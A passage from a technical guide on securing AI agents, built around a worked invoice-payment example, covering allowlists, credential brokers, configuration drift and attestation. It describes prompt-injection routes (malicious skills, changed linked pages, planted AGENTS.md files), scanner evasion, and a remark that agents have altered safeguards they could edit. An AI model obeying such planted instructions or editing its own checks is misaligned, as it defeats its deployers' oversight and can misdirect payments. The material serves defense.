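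Anthropic calls centrally downloaded settings "a client-side control, not a security boundary". A user can bypass them without administrator rights on a computer that their company doesn't manage. Anthropic says Claude Code doesn't download them if the user has set a different address for the model, so a developer who switches to an API router may also bypass the company's central policy. A policy file on the machine still applies.

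Some settings restrict less than they appear to. In Claude Code, an administrator who chooses a model for everyone sets only a default, and needs a separate list to restrict which models people can use. Codex's allowlist for local MCP servers checks the command that starts the server, but this doesn't show that the program's code is unchanged. Neither agent's settings apply to other agents that the developer installs.

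Managed settings also give administrators the power to add hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points. Claude Code prompts interactive users to approve downloaded hooks, but it applies them without approval in unattended runs. Anyone who takes over an administrator's account could therefore run commands on machines running unattended agents.

### Limiting who receives data

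An outbound allowlist limits where the agent can send data. It works best for an agent with a few fixed destinations. An agent that does open-ended research needs too many destinations to list, so McKerchar suggests starting by recording its traffic and raising alarms for large uploads or newly registered domains.

Even a short list of allowed domains can let an agent send data to an attacker. GitHub, for example, hosts both the company's repositories and an attacker's, so allowing the domain lets the agent send data to either. The deployer also needs to restrict which account or repository the agent can use.

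Permitted recipients often get more private data than they need. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) gave 20 everyday tasks to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B. Between 81% and 88% of the tool calls contained unnecessary private data. Telling the models to minimise such data lowered this to between 36% and 76%, depending on the model.

Their software, ToolMinimize, rewrites each call before it leaves. It measures the exposure as

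PC = Σ S × E × N

where the sum covers every private item it detects. S is the item's sensitivity, from 1 to 4. E is the exposure to the recipient, from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company without a data agreement. N is 1 if the tool doesn't need the item and 0 if it does.

In one example, a user asks about the weather near an oncologist's office, and the agent sends the weather service the name and full address of a cancer centre. The name scores 4, and the street and postcode score 3 each, for a total of 10. ToolMinimize replaces them with "New York, NY", which scores 0.

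On 307 calls from three models, this reduced the total score by 81% to 92%. But the score counts only what the software detects, and its default patterns found 43.5% of direct identifiers such as phone numbers and email addresses. When Li and Xu ran 20 rewritten tasks against imitation services, 16 gave an equivalent result. The other four failed because ToolMinimize had removed addresses that a maps tool needed.

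*AGATE* has a similar difficulty recognising data by its content. It compares outgoing calls with material from protected sources. In tests, rewriting a value got past this check, and 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios included a refusal.

The invoice agent's recipients need the same few fields every time, so it doesn't need software to guess what is private. The log storage service, for example, can receive only the time, the tool's name, the supplier's number and whether the payment passed, which leaves it no prices to disclose.

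### Limiting what the agent can do

An agent that holds a password can use it for anything the password allows. A credential broker keeps the password elsewhere and uses it on the agent's behalf. Microsoft's broker works as follows:

1. A program in the microVM asks for a credential in the usual way and receives a handle, a string that is useless elsewhere.
2. The program sends its request, with the handle, through a proxy outside the microVM.
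3. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to the current tool call, that the destination and operation are the approved ones, and that nobody has used the handle before.
4. The proxy replaces the handle with a short-lived credential and forwards the request.

The real credential never enters the agent's files, memory or prompts. The destination must be fixed because, McKerchar warns, a compromised agent that can choose the address can make a general-purpose broker send the credential to an attacker. For sensitive services, McKerchar recommends tools that build the whole request, so the agent chooses only the tool and a few parameters.

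A broker doesn't stop the agent from misusing an operation it has permission to perform. It also doesn't hide passwords that appear in a tool's results, as happened in Microsoft's incident with the memorised credential. Microsoft is testing a filter for such passwords. OpenAI advises treating stopping the agent and revoking its access as two separate steps in an emergency, because a credential already issued may keep working after the agent stops.

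Spending limits and approvals restrict the operations themselves. *AGATE* records an approval as a hash of the tool's name and exact parameters, together with an expiry time and a number of uses. An approval to draft $4,800 for one supplier therefore doesn't cover $4,801 or another supplier. An administrator can also authorise payments in advance, with one limit per payment and another for the total. The total is limited because an attacker could otherwise split a large payment into many small ones. If *AGATE* can't determine the amount, the authorisation doesn't apply.

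A payment can meet the limits on amount and recipient and still fall outside the agent's job. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices an expiring subscription to a document-signing service and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The supplier and amount may be permitted, but the payment commits the company to a new contract. If the agent can pay only against an existing purchase order, a person has to decide whether to renew.

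People who receive too many approval requests stop reading them. Microsoft currently lets its agent read without approval, requires approval for every change, and blocks deletions. It is building a separate guard that would allow low-risk changes without approval, but describes this as the least settled part of its design. When approval is still required, OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the resource and the destination, because reviewers can judge little from a familiar tool's name.

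### Keeping changes from lasting

A party that can change the agent's configuration or memory can influence it long after losing access. Configuration should therefore be read-only to the agent. McKerchar suggests that an agent that needs a new tool should propose the change for a person to review. If a malicious email tells the agent to install something, the reviewer then sees a suspicious proposal and can reject it before it changes the agent.

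Restoring a saved state can also bring back revoked permissions. When *Agent libOS* creates a process from a saved state, it compares the saved permissions with the current ones and drops any that have since been revoked.

An agent's memory should be separated by user and by task. In Microsoft's design, a low-privilege user can't write to memory that later guides an administrator's session. The invoice agent can avoid the problem by keeping no memory, because the purchase orders and the register contain what it needs for each invoice.

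### Private data, untrusted content and outside communication

An agent should not have access to private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world all at once, because an attacker can use the content to make the agent send the data out. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta". A broader version, the Agents Rule of Two, allows an agent to do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change things outside itself.

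Removing any one of three things stops an attacker from using an agent to steal private data: access to that data, exposure to untrusted content, or the ability to send data out. For example, an agent that summarises private files and incoming email is much safer if it can't send anything. But McKerchar observes that people usually want agents because they combine all three, and that companies have abandoned trials of agents too restricted to be useful.

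The original rule also protects only secrets. An agent that sees nothing private but reads suppliers' emails and can make payments satisfies the rule, yet a false email can still make it pay a thief. The broader version limits changes as well as communication, but it still concerns only people who influence the agent through text. A cloud company can copy the machine's memory without sending the model any text, and Microsoft's agent shut down a virtual machine by mistake without any text from an attacker.

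Dividing the work between two agents may not help either. If one agent reads emails and private prices and the other communicates with suppliers, the prices can pass between them through messages or shared memory. The company has to apply the rule to the whole connected system, including the agents' memory.

The invoice agent needs private prices, suppliers' emails and a way to pay. The company can't remove any of the three completely, but it can limit the agent's outside communication to a few fixed forms.

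### A restricted configuration for the invoice agent

In the configuration below, the company runs a small gateway on its own machine. All traffic from the rented machine passes through the gateway, which holds the keys and checks each payment. The company connects directly to the model provider, without a router.

```
INSTRUCT
  may start tasks:      accounts manager, through company sign-in
  accepts invoices:     signed email from addresses on purchasing's file
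  all other text:       data only

SUPPLY CODE             (refuse anything not listed)
  harness:              one version, by hash; no automatic updates
  order server:         company copy, by hash; order database only
  PDF scripts:          company copy, by hash; no network
  skill instructions:   written by the company
  tools:                read_order, draft_payment, ask_person

RECEIVE DATA            (refuse anything not listed)
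  model provider:       current invoice and order; provider's tools off
  log service:          time, tool, supplier number, decision

ACT
  keys:                 gateway only
  order database:       read-only
  draft_payment:
    account             on invoice = in register
    amount              <= unpaid part of order, and <= $5,000
    total per day       <= $20,000
    payment reference   order number, added by gateway
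  bank:                 refuse accounts outside the register
  failed drafts:        to accounts manager, never to clerk

PERSIST
  configuration:        read-only; two administrators approve changes
  agent memory:         none between invoices
  account recovery:     never through company email
```

The clerk still phones the supplier before changing the register. The clerk can't start tasks or edit purchasing's list of addresses. Otherwise, the clerk could put a false account in the register and submit an invoice with the same account number, and the invoice would pass the comparison.

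Suppliers can read the payment reference, so the gateway adds it instead of the model. Otherwise, a malicious email could make the model include another supplier's prices. The provider's own tools are turned off because a web search that runs on the provider's machines would bypass the company's outbound allowlist.

OpenAI advises placing a control as close as possible to the effect it limits. Here the bank refuses payments to unknown accounts, so even someone who controls both the rented machine and the gateway can't add a recipient.

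The next table applies this configuration to the earlier list of parties and to the text-recognition company that the PDF skill brought in. "Removed" means the party can no longer break the property. "Confined" means it can break the property only with another party's help. A dash means the property didn't depend on the party before this configuration.

| Party | Payments | Prices | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
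| Suppliers and users of their mailboxes | Confined | Confined | Register and phone call; agent can't send email |
| Email provider | Confined | Unchanged | Still carries every invoice |
| Skill author | Confined | Confined | Reviewed scripts with no network |
| Operator of the skill site | Removed | Removed | Company uses its own copy |
| MCP server's developer | Confined | Confined | Server reaches only the order database |
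| Search company | Removed | Removed | No web search |
| Publishers of web pages | Removed | Removed | No web search |
| API router | Removed | Removed | Direct connection to the provider |
| Model provider | Confined | Unchanged | Still reads every prompt |
| Model's trainer | Confined | Confined | Model has only the listed tools |
| Harness developer | Confined | Confined | Traffic and payments pass through the gateway |
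| Cloud company | Confined | Unchanged | Can still read the machine's memory |
| Bank | Unchanged | – | Still makes the payments |
| Registrar | Confined | Unchanged | The provider's registrar replaces the router's |
| Certificate authorities | Confined | Unchanged | Can still help a network operator impersonate the provider |
| Company's account administrators | Confined | Unchanged | Two must approve changes, but each can still read data |
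| Log storage service | – | Removed | Receives no prices |
| Text-recognition company | Removed | Removed | A person handles scanned invoices |

Every control also adds the people who maintain it to the list of parties the company must trust. That list now includes the clerk and the sandbox's suppliers, though none of them alone can break either property. The gateway's developers and software suppliers are a greater concern. They can't misdirect a payment without the clerk, but they can disclose prices, just as the router could, because the gateway handles every prompt in plain text. The company should keep the gateway small enough to review in full.

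Before these changes, 14 parties could each misdirect a payment, whatever the model did. Now only the bank can. With the same illustrative 1% yearly risk for each party, the chance of a misdirected payment falls from 13.1% to about 1.1%. The bank accounts for 1%, and most of the rest comes from the clerk acting with one of ten other parties:

0.01 × (1 − 0.99^10) ≈ 0.1%

The prices are harder to protect than the payments, because a second check can stop a false payment before the money moves but can't stop someone who must read the prices from copying them. The number of parties that could disclose them alone falls from 13 to six: the email provider, the model provider, the cloud company, the provider's registrar, the company's administrators and whoever maintains the gateway. The yearly chance of disclosure falls from 12.2% to 5.9%.

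## Why does a checked list of parties go out of date?

The invoice agent's restricted configuration is accurate on the day the company approves it. After that, suppliers publish new versions, domain names get new owners, and administrators grant a permission for one urgent job and forget to remove it. An attacker can also wait until after the review to change anything.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because a thing can change between when someone checks it and when a program uses it. Suppose an agent depends on ten components, and each has an independent 5% chance per month (an invented figure) of getting a new version, owner or permission. The chance that nothing on the list has changed is 0.95^10, or about 60%, after one month, and 0.95^60, or about 5%, after six. Most changes will be harmless, but the company can't know which ones without looking.

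### A link to a page that changed

In June 2026, Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo of the security company AIR published an experiment with a skill for designing web pages with Stitch, a Google tool. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, compared their account with the traces the experiment had left on GitHub and found no malicious line in the skill's file. The file told the agent to follow Stitch's online installation instructions without involving the user. Hoppe points out that an honest author might write the same instruction for a new tool. The only thing wrong was the link, which led to a site that AIR controlled instead of Google's.

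At first the link led to the genuine Stitch documentation. AIR got the skill into a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars and advertised it on Instagram. Scanners from Cisco, NVIDIA and the skills.sh registry rated the skill safe. AIR then replaced the linked page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, which AIR used to count the agents it had reached.

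A company that approved this skill would have listed its author, the collection's maintainers and Google. Its review would have covered what the author had written, but whoever could edit the linked page could direct the agent. In AIR's test that was the author, but it can also be a stranger. In September, Manifold Security found that placeholder domains, dummy addresses that people put in examples, were redirecting some visitors to scams. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that 349 skills cited such domains. Those skills became riskier without any change to their files.

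The public learned of the experiment from AIR. The Hacker News (2026) cautions that AIR is the only source for the claims that it reached about 26,000 agents, that some were on corporate accounts, and that it could have taken full control of them all. AIR had a commercial interest in the result. It was launching a managed marketplace for skills, and it now sells a firewall that vets skills, plugins and MCP servers, as Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*.

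The evidence is stronger for the method than for the numbers. Three weeks earlier, another security company, Trail of Bits, had adjusted malicious skills until they passed several of the same scanners. Anthropic's documentation already warned that a skill's outside links can change after a review. Using more scanners may not help much. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* cites research in which seven scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of their combined warnings.

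Rescanning the skill wouldn't have revealed the change, because its file stayed the same. Allowing it to fetch only reviewed content at run time would have worked. The invoice agent's PDF scripts have no network access, and the company wrote the skill's instructions itself, so no outside page can add to them.

MCP servers that run on someone else's machine have the same weakness. Red Hat (2026) notes that the servers' operators can change what they return without changing the code that a deployer reviews. The deployer can't keep a copy of such a server and so has to limit what the server's answers can affect.

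### A pin that the agent didn't verify

GitHub and similar sites store code with Git, which identifies each saved version of a project, called a commit, by a hash. A marketplace for agent plugins can review one commit and pin it by recording its hash, and agents should then install exactly that commit.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, describes how pinning a plugin to an approved commit failed in four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Each agent requested the approved commit but didn't check that it had received that commit. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the approved version.

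If h is the recorded hash and x is the code that arrives, the agent should run x only if

H(x) = h

where H computes the hash. The four agents used h to request the code but never made this comparison. A list of trusted parties would have included the plugin's author, but only for the version already reviewed. In fact, anyone who controlled the repository later could replace that version, including a buyer or a thief. Claude Code and Codex also updated plugins automatically by default, so an installed plugin could change without the user doing anything.

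According to *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026), AIR built working demonstrations of the flaw in May and reported it in June. Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0. Microsoft hadn't released a fix for Copilot when AIR published its report. Google retired Gemini CLI instead of fixing it.

AIR's figure of "millions of agents" is its own estimate of how many agents had the flaw, not a count of attacks. AIR also claims that someone took over the repositories behind 925 skills already in use, affecting 134,000 agents. These numbers also come from AIR alone, but they concern the kind of change of control that pinning should protect against.

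AIR argues that marketplaces couldn't fully solve the problem, because the agent itself fetches the code that the hash refers to. A deployer could have caught the substitution, however the repository's owner had arranged it, by hashing the installed files and comparing the result with the hash of the reviewed copy. The invoice agent has a further protection because it loads the scripts from the company's own copy, so the original author couldn't replace the files even if the harness failed to check the hash.

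### An official extension replaced on one marketplace

On 29 October 2026, the marketplace for Cursor, an AI code editor, offered a malicious version of the official Claude Code extension. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that the security group OpenSourceMalware disclosed the malicious version. The package carried Anthropic's name and contained the real extension, with 66 lines of code added at the front. Those lines added an attacker's key for logging in to the machine remotely, kept the malware running, and sent out details such as the user's name and the names of stored passwords and keys, but not their values.

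Cursor traced the malicious version of this extension to a break-in at Cursor's own marketplace. Anthropic hadn't made that version, though a user would reasonably have listed Anthropic as the party behind the extension. The break-in gave the intruder the power of a distributor, which many users wouldn't have thought to list. The invoice agent's original list gave the skill site's operator a separate row for the same reason.

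Cursor says that at most 5,000 users installed the malicious version, over about 11 hours. It is well placed to count them, but it also has an interest in reporting a low number. It also says the attacker couldn't have logged in to most Mac and Windows machines, because the extension lacked the administrator rights needed to turn on remote access. The extension still added the key to those machines.

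Comparing the package's hash with that of a previously reviewed copy would have excluded the new version, provided that the company installed updates only after reviewing them. Checking the package's name would not have helped. Jenn Gile, a co-founder of OpenSourceMalware, said anyone with automatic updates switched on could have received the new version.

A company that can't review every update could wait a day before installing each one. A day's wait would have kept out this extension and the malicious LiteLLM packages, but not the cloned Paperclip skills, which stayed available for three weeks. Waiting also delays security fixes, so urgent ones need a quicker review instead. The delay protects the company only if someone else examines the new version in the meantime.

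The same extension name can also belong to different publishers on different marketplaces. TechRepublic's *77 Counterfeit Open VSX Extensions Collected Developer and CI/CD Data* reports that in July Pluto Security identified 150 names on Open VSX, another marketplace for editor extensions, that could lead to packages from unrelated accounts. An approved list should therefore record where each component comes from as well as its name, version and hash.

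### An instruction file in the downloads folder

Many coding agents load an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md, from their working folder. Developers use it to describe a project's rules, and the agents treat it as directions from their users.

On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a file of this kind in the downloads folder of a customer's computer. An agent working in that folder read the file and tried to install a software package that researchers already knew to be malicious. Forever says its software stopped the agent before any of the package's code ran. The company couldn't determine who wrote the file or how it got there.

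The computer's owner might have listed the agent's developer, the model provider and the makers of the installed tools, but the agent took orders from somebody who could put a file in an ordinary folder. Forever says that a website can put a file there without the user clicking anything. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) explains that similar files took control of Codex and Claude Code only in Forever's own tests. *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (KIberblick, 2026) adds that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents and that nobody has independently checked its figures.

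An allowlist of packages would have stopped this installation. Starting the agent only in a folder the deployer controls would have kept it from reading the file.

An update to the agent can also turn an existing file into a source of instructions. According to KIberblick, Claude Code began reading AGENTS.md files in September 2026 when a folder has no CLAUDE.md, Claude Code's own type of instruction file. An AGENTS.md file that it ignored in August could therefore direct it a month later, even if nobody had edited the file.

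The invoice agent could have this problem if its harness saves email attachments in the folder where the agent starts. A supplier could then attach a file called AGENTS.md, and the harness might load it as instructions before the rule that treats emails as data takes effect. The company can prevent this by starting the agent in an empty, read-only folder, storing attachments elsewhere and turning off the automatic loading of instruction files.

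### Comparing the live configuration with the approved one

An instruction file can do lasting harm if it leads the agent to change its own settings. For example, if the file asks the agent to register a new MCP server and the agent can edit its settings, the server's operator might keep influencing the agent after the user deletes the file. Attackers have also changed settings directly. Trent describes malware from the Shai-Hulud family that adds commands to Claude Code's settings so that they run whenever a session starts. Removing the infected package may leave those commands in place. Agents themselves have also altered safeguards that they could edit.

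Configuration drift is the difference between the settings that someone approved and the settings in use. If A is the set of approved entries and L is the set of live ones, a comparison has to look for two things:

- L \ A, the entries in use that nobody approved, such as an extra server or login key
- A \ L, the approved entries that are missing, such as a rule that blocks unknown bank accounts

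A program that looks only for additions would miss a deleted rule. For the invoice agent, the comparison should cover the harness's settings, the hashes of all installed code, the tools offered to the model, the permitted network addresses, and the bank's and gateway's payment rules. It should also cover login keys and scheduled tasks on the rented machine, both of which the malicious Claude Code extension changed.

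The company should run the comparison from its own machine and keep the approved copy where neither the agent nor the cloud company can edit it. Otherwise, someone who changes the live settings could change the approved copy to match. The cloud company could still misreport what is on the rented machine, so the comparison is better at finding mistakes and other people's changes than at exposing a dishonest cloud company.

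Frequent checks are practical only if they don't produce too many alarms. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes how the company Workloft ran an NVIDIA scanner on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. A full scan took just over five minutes and produced 276 serious warnings, not counting thousands caused by a single rule. The team read all 276 by hand and found that only seven were accurate and none involved malicious code. Workloft now scans every night and raises an alarm only for findings that nobody has reviewed.

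This makes a nightly scan manageable, but each dismissal should apply only to the exact file contents somebody reviewed. If Workloft dismissed a warning by the file's name alone, an attacker could later put malicious code in that file and the scanner would not report it. The team also tested the scanner on ten malicious skills of its own, and the scanner blocked nine. With ten samples, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. The scanner ran without a network connection, so it couldn't have detected a change to a linked page.

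### Testing that excluded parties are refused

A setting can be present and still have no effect. All four agents in AIR's report supported pinning, and anyone who looked at a plugin's entry would have seen the right hash. The company therefore needs to try the actions its controls should block. The table gives some invoice agent tests that use dummy accounts and harmless files.

| Test | Expected result |
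|---|---|
| Draft a payment to an account outside the register | The gateway refuses it |
| Send the same draft straight to the bank | The bank refuses it |
| Change one character in a PDF script | The harness refuses to load the script |
| Connect from the rented machine to an unlisted address | The connection fails |
| Start an unlisted MCP server | The server doesn't start |
| Attach an instruction file to an invoice | The file's text doesn't appear among the agent's standing instructions |
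| Sign in as an administrator who has left | The sign-in fails |

The company should also submit a legitimate test invoice each time. If that invoice fails too, the refusals may only mean a connection is down. The bank's rule needs a separate test because the gateway would normally stop the bad draft before it reached the bank, so a fault in the rule would go unnoticed.

Testing the model in the same way gives weaker evidence. If the company sent the agent 20 malicious emails and the model ignored them all, the true failure rate could still be as high as 13.9% at 95% confidence, since 0.861^20 is about 5%. That assumes the emails are independent and typical of what an attacker would send. The company would learn more by checking that the harness and gateway would have stopped the action if the model had obeyed.

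The tests are most useful for the company's own controls, which should handle a test the same way as a real payment. An outside service may misbehave only under specific conditions, as some routers did, so a test can miss the problem.

### What should trigger another review

The company can compare settings every night and run the refusal tests every week, but a person needs to recheck the list of parties after some changes.

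A new version of a component is the easiest change to notice, because its hash is different. The reviewer can then read only what has changed since the approved version, including any new dependencies in its lower layers. A harness update needs more attention, because it may change which files count as instructions or which settings the harness enforces.

A change of owner may leave every hash the same. The company can watch for new maintainers on package sites, changes in a domain's registration and announcements of takeovers. It should also ask its main suppliers to report a sale or a new subcontractor. It can still miss some changes, since a thief who takes over an account won't announce it. If the company reviews and stores its own copies, a new owner can affect only future updates, which the company will examine before installing them.

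A new permission can put a party back on the list after the company has confined it. Suppose the accounts department asks for the invoice agent to email each supplier a confirmation of payment. No component or owner has changed, but if the model obeyed a malicious email from one supplier, the agent could include another supplier's prices in the confirmation. The first supplier could then once again obtain those prices without any other party's help. The company can avoid this by having ordinary code write the confirmation from a fixed template and by giving the agent no control over the text or the recipient.

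## Can an agent be made independent of its deployer and host?

So far the deployer has been the party at risk, but the deployer could also harm other people who rely on the agent. Suppose the invoice agent's company tells a supplier that "the agent" rejected the supplier's invoice. The supplier can't tell whether the agent decided this on its own, a manager told it to, or somebody wrote the message without running the agent. The company's allowlists and hashes don't reassure the supplier, because the company controls them.

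The problem is worse for agents that developers present as independent, such as those that invest other people's money or settle disputes.

### Agents whose makers can speak for them

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) says that developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and that others allegedly made agents advertise cryptocurrency tokens or approve salaries. It cites a few posts on X from 2024, which are accusations by other users rather than findings of an investigation. One post accuses the developer of an agent called Raiba of writing the agent's messages.

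Such accusations are hard to settle. Truth Terminal, for example, was an AI persona on X whose operator copied the model's output and posted it by hand, according to Nous Research, a company that develops AI models. The operator may have copied everything faithfully, but also held the account's password, so followers couldn't tell the model's words from a person's. A promise to forget the password wouldn't have helped, because nobody could check that the operator had forgotten it.

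Grigor and colleagues also reviewed seven platforms for "autonomous" agents. On four, the operator controls the agent completely, and the other three offer only partial protection.

### How attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a computer that the processor protects even from the machine's own administrator. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that it separates three roles: running the chip, securing it and controlling the data. A cloud company can run the chip while the chip's maker secures it and a customer controls the data. Attestation lets outsiders check which program is inside. The whole process has four steps:

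1. **Isolation.** The processor keeps the program's memory apart from the rest of the machine, usually by encrypting it. The host can stop the program but isn't supposed to be able to read or change it.
2. **Measurement.** As the program loads, the hardware computes a hash, m, of the exact code and starting settings.
3. **Signed statement.** The hardware signs a document that contains m and a few bytes supplied by the program. These usually cover a random number from the person checking and the program's public key. A chain of certificates links the signature to the hardware's maker.
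4. **Comparison.** The person checking compiles the published source code and computes its hash, m*. They accept the program only if the signature is valid, m = m*, and the random number is the one they sent.

The random number stops the host from reusing an old statement. The public key ties the statement to one connection, so the host can't show a visitor one program's statement and then connect the visitor to a different program.

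The fourth step works only if everyone who compiles the source gets exactly the same file, and often the source isn't published. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, which is building a network on such hardware, gives Google's cloud as an example. Google publishes the start-up firmware for its protected machines without the source code, so customers can confirm which firmware is running but can't easily find out what it does.

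A matching hash shows only which program is running, not whether its author hid a back door in the published code.

### TEE_HEE

In 2024, a team from Nous Research and Teleport/Flashbots tried to lock themselves out of an agent's accounts. The agent, TEE_HEE, posted on X every 30 minutes and could send and receive the cryptocurrency ether. It ran in a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX technology, with no administrator login.

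The wallet was easy, because the program could generate the key inside the protected machine and never release it. The X account was harder, because the developers already knew its password. They transferred it as follows:

1. The developers gave the program the login for an email account at Cock.li, a provider that allows accounts with no recovery method. The program checked that the account had none and changed the password to one that only it knew.
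2. The program logged in to X and changed that password too. It made the Cock.li address the account's contact and removed every phone number, connected app and open session.
3. It then requested a signed statement containing the account's name. Because the published code did this only after changing the passwords, the statement was evidence that the program alone held them.
4. It obtained a token that let it post through X's programming interface.

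This kept out the developers but not the companies whose services the agent used. X could still suspend the agent's account, delete its posts, reset its password or post in its name. Cock.li's operator could have taken over the account by requesting a password reset and reading the email. The developers also state that they trusted OpenRouter to handle the agent's model requests faithfully.

They mention that, as a partial remedy, the agent could sign each post with its wallet key. X could then delete a post but couldn't forge one, as long as readers check the signatures. They also suggest that platforms run their own login systems in attested hardware.

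### A proof for each component

TEE_HEE depended on one kind of proof. VET, which Grigor and colleagues published in December 2025, lets an agent use different proofs for different components. Its Agent Identity Document (AID) lists the model and every tool, along with a method, V, for checking the output of each:

AID = {(model, V₀), (tool 1, V₁), …, (tool n, Vₙ)}

The agent's identifier is a hash of this document, so a new model version or an extra tool changes the identifier. An outsider can check an output by verifying the proof for each step and confirming that the steps fit together, with each tool's result appearing in the next prompt. The researchers prove that forging an output requires forging the proof for at least one component.

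Most agents use models that run on a provider's machines, and the large providers don't sign their responses. VET therefore uses web proofs, which need no change by the provider:

1. The host and a third party, called the notary, jointly open an encrypted connection to the provider. Neither can complete it alone, but only the host can read the messages.
2. The host sends the prompt and receives the response.
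3. The notary signs a fingerprint of the exchange without seeing its contents.
4. The host shows an outsider the relevant parts and hides the rest, such as its access key. The outsider checks them against the notary's signature and the request format in the AID.

For public data such as market prices, the researchers prefer a TEE proxy, a program in protected hardware that forwards requests and certifies the replies. It is faster but handles everything in plain text. The table compares response times for a short message, with multiples relative to a direct call.

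| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web proof, 1st message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 1.05× | 1.51× | 3.35× |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.09× | 1.37× | 3.67× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 1.02× | 1.16× | 1.93× |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 1.00× | 1.77× | 7.89× |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.18× | 1.77× | 6.70× |

Grigor and colleagues put the overhead of web proofs at typically under 3 times that of a direct call, which holds for the first message but for only one of the five models by the 32nd. The overhead grows because each request resends the whole conversation, giving the notary more to process. They suggest summarising older messages to keep conversations short.

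A cryptographic proof of the model's computation would also show that the provider had run the right model, which a web proof can't do. But in one comparison, such a proof took about 15 seconds per token for a network with 61,000 weights, roughly a millionth the size of a modern language model.

To show that the system works, the researchers built a trading agent, VeriTrade. It gets prices through a TEE proxy and decisions from Claude Haiku 4.5, authenticated with a web proof. An authenticated decision took 5.8 seconds on average, or 4.2 seconds when they used a proxy for the model as well. These delays hardly matter for an agent that trades a few times a day.

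### Genuine outputs that the host chose

Grigor and colleagues state that authentic outputs don't make an agent independent. The host can still delay an output, suppress it or run the agent again. Suppose VeriTrade would recommend buying a certain token in 10% of runs, and its host wants it to buy. If the host runs the agent 20 times and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one buy recommendation is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 87.8%. The host can publish that recommendation with a valid proof and discard the other outputs. Protected hardware has the same weakness if the host can restart the program with the same input.

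VET also can't show that a proof is recent, so a host could present last week's recommendation as today's. The researchers propose adding timestamps or public random numbers, which would expose an old proof but not how many other runs the host had thrown away.

A dishonest model provider can break the property "every published output came from the declared agent" on its own, by returning something the named model didn't produce. The host can break it with the notary's help, by signing an exchange that never happened. So {provider} and {host, notary} are both minimal failure sets. Dividing the notary's job among several organisations would force the host to corrupt more of them.

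### A router that its operator can't read

In June 2026, *The Proxy Knows Too Much* applied attestation to the API router, whose operator can normally read and alter everything that passes through it. Its design, AEGIS, puts only the part of the router that handles messages inside protected hardware. Customer logins, billing and the choice of provider account stay on the operator's ordinary machine.

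A small program beside the agent checks the attestation before sending anything. The encrypted connection ends inside the protected region, where the relay forwards each request and response unchanged. The operator can choose a provider from a short list but can't add an address, because the list is part of the measured code. The customer has approved all three routes on the prototype's list.

The researchers tried four classes of attack: rewriting tool calls, swapping software packages, altering calls only under certain conditions, and copying secrets. All four worked on an ordinary router but failed on AEGIS. The operator never has the plain text, so AEGIS doesn't have to recognise an attack to stop it. The relay added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, including about 2 milliseconds from the protected hardware. A 4 MB request took 183 milliseconds longer.

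The customer still has to read the relay's code, or rely on someone who has, which is why the researchers kept it to 851 lines. They also planted ten faults in the code to test whether coding agents could help review it. Codex found eight, Claude Code found all ten, and neither reported a fault in the clean version. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose the faults themselves, and a malicious author would try to make a fault harder to find.

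AEGIS doesn't hide the size and timing of messages. When a model sends its answer piece by piece, an observer can sometimes reconstruct text from the lengths of the encrypted pieces. The router's operator is unusually well placed to do this, because it sees every message and can practise on its own messages.

The prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. According to the Ritual employee's essay, these don't encrypt memory or protect against an Amazon insider with physical access. A customer who uses the prototype no longer has to trust the router's operator but does have to trust Amazon, which is still an improvement if the router already ran on Amazon's cloud.

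*AgenTEE* protects more of the system by running the agent, the model and outside applications in separate protected virtual machines on the user's device. The owner of each component checks its virtual machine's attestation before sending in code or model weights. This added less than 5.15% to the running time, measured on a prototype because nobody yet sells hardware with the required Arm technology. Since the model runs locally, the agent doesn't have to trust the provider's servers, but it must still trust whoever trained the model.

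### Several operators who post deposits

Several organisations can also run the same agent and compare results. In Olas, a platform for such agents, each operator runs at least one copy and locks up a deposit on a blockchain. If one copy misbehaves, the others can submit evidence and its operator loses the deposit. According to Olas' *Threat model*, the agent typically keeps running correctly if no more than a third of the copies are malicious.

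With four independent operators running one copy each, the agent can therefore tolerate one dishonest operator. If each has the illustrative 1% yearly chance of misconduct, the chance that two or more misbehave is 0.06%. But every operator's copy contains the agent's secrets, so the chance that at least one of the four leaks them is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. Adding operators makes the agent's actions more reliable but its secrets less safe. The Ritual employee's essay makes the same point and notes that cryptography can split a secret among operators, but with a large loss of speed.

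Language models complicate the comparison because two honestly run copies can give different answers to the same prompt. The operators therefore need a rule for choosing one. They may also all use the same model provider, whose misconduct would then affect every copy. A deposit deters an operator only if cheating would earn less than the deposit.

### Who remains

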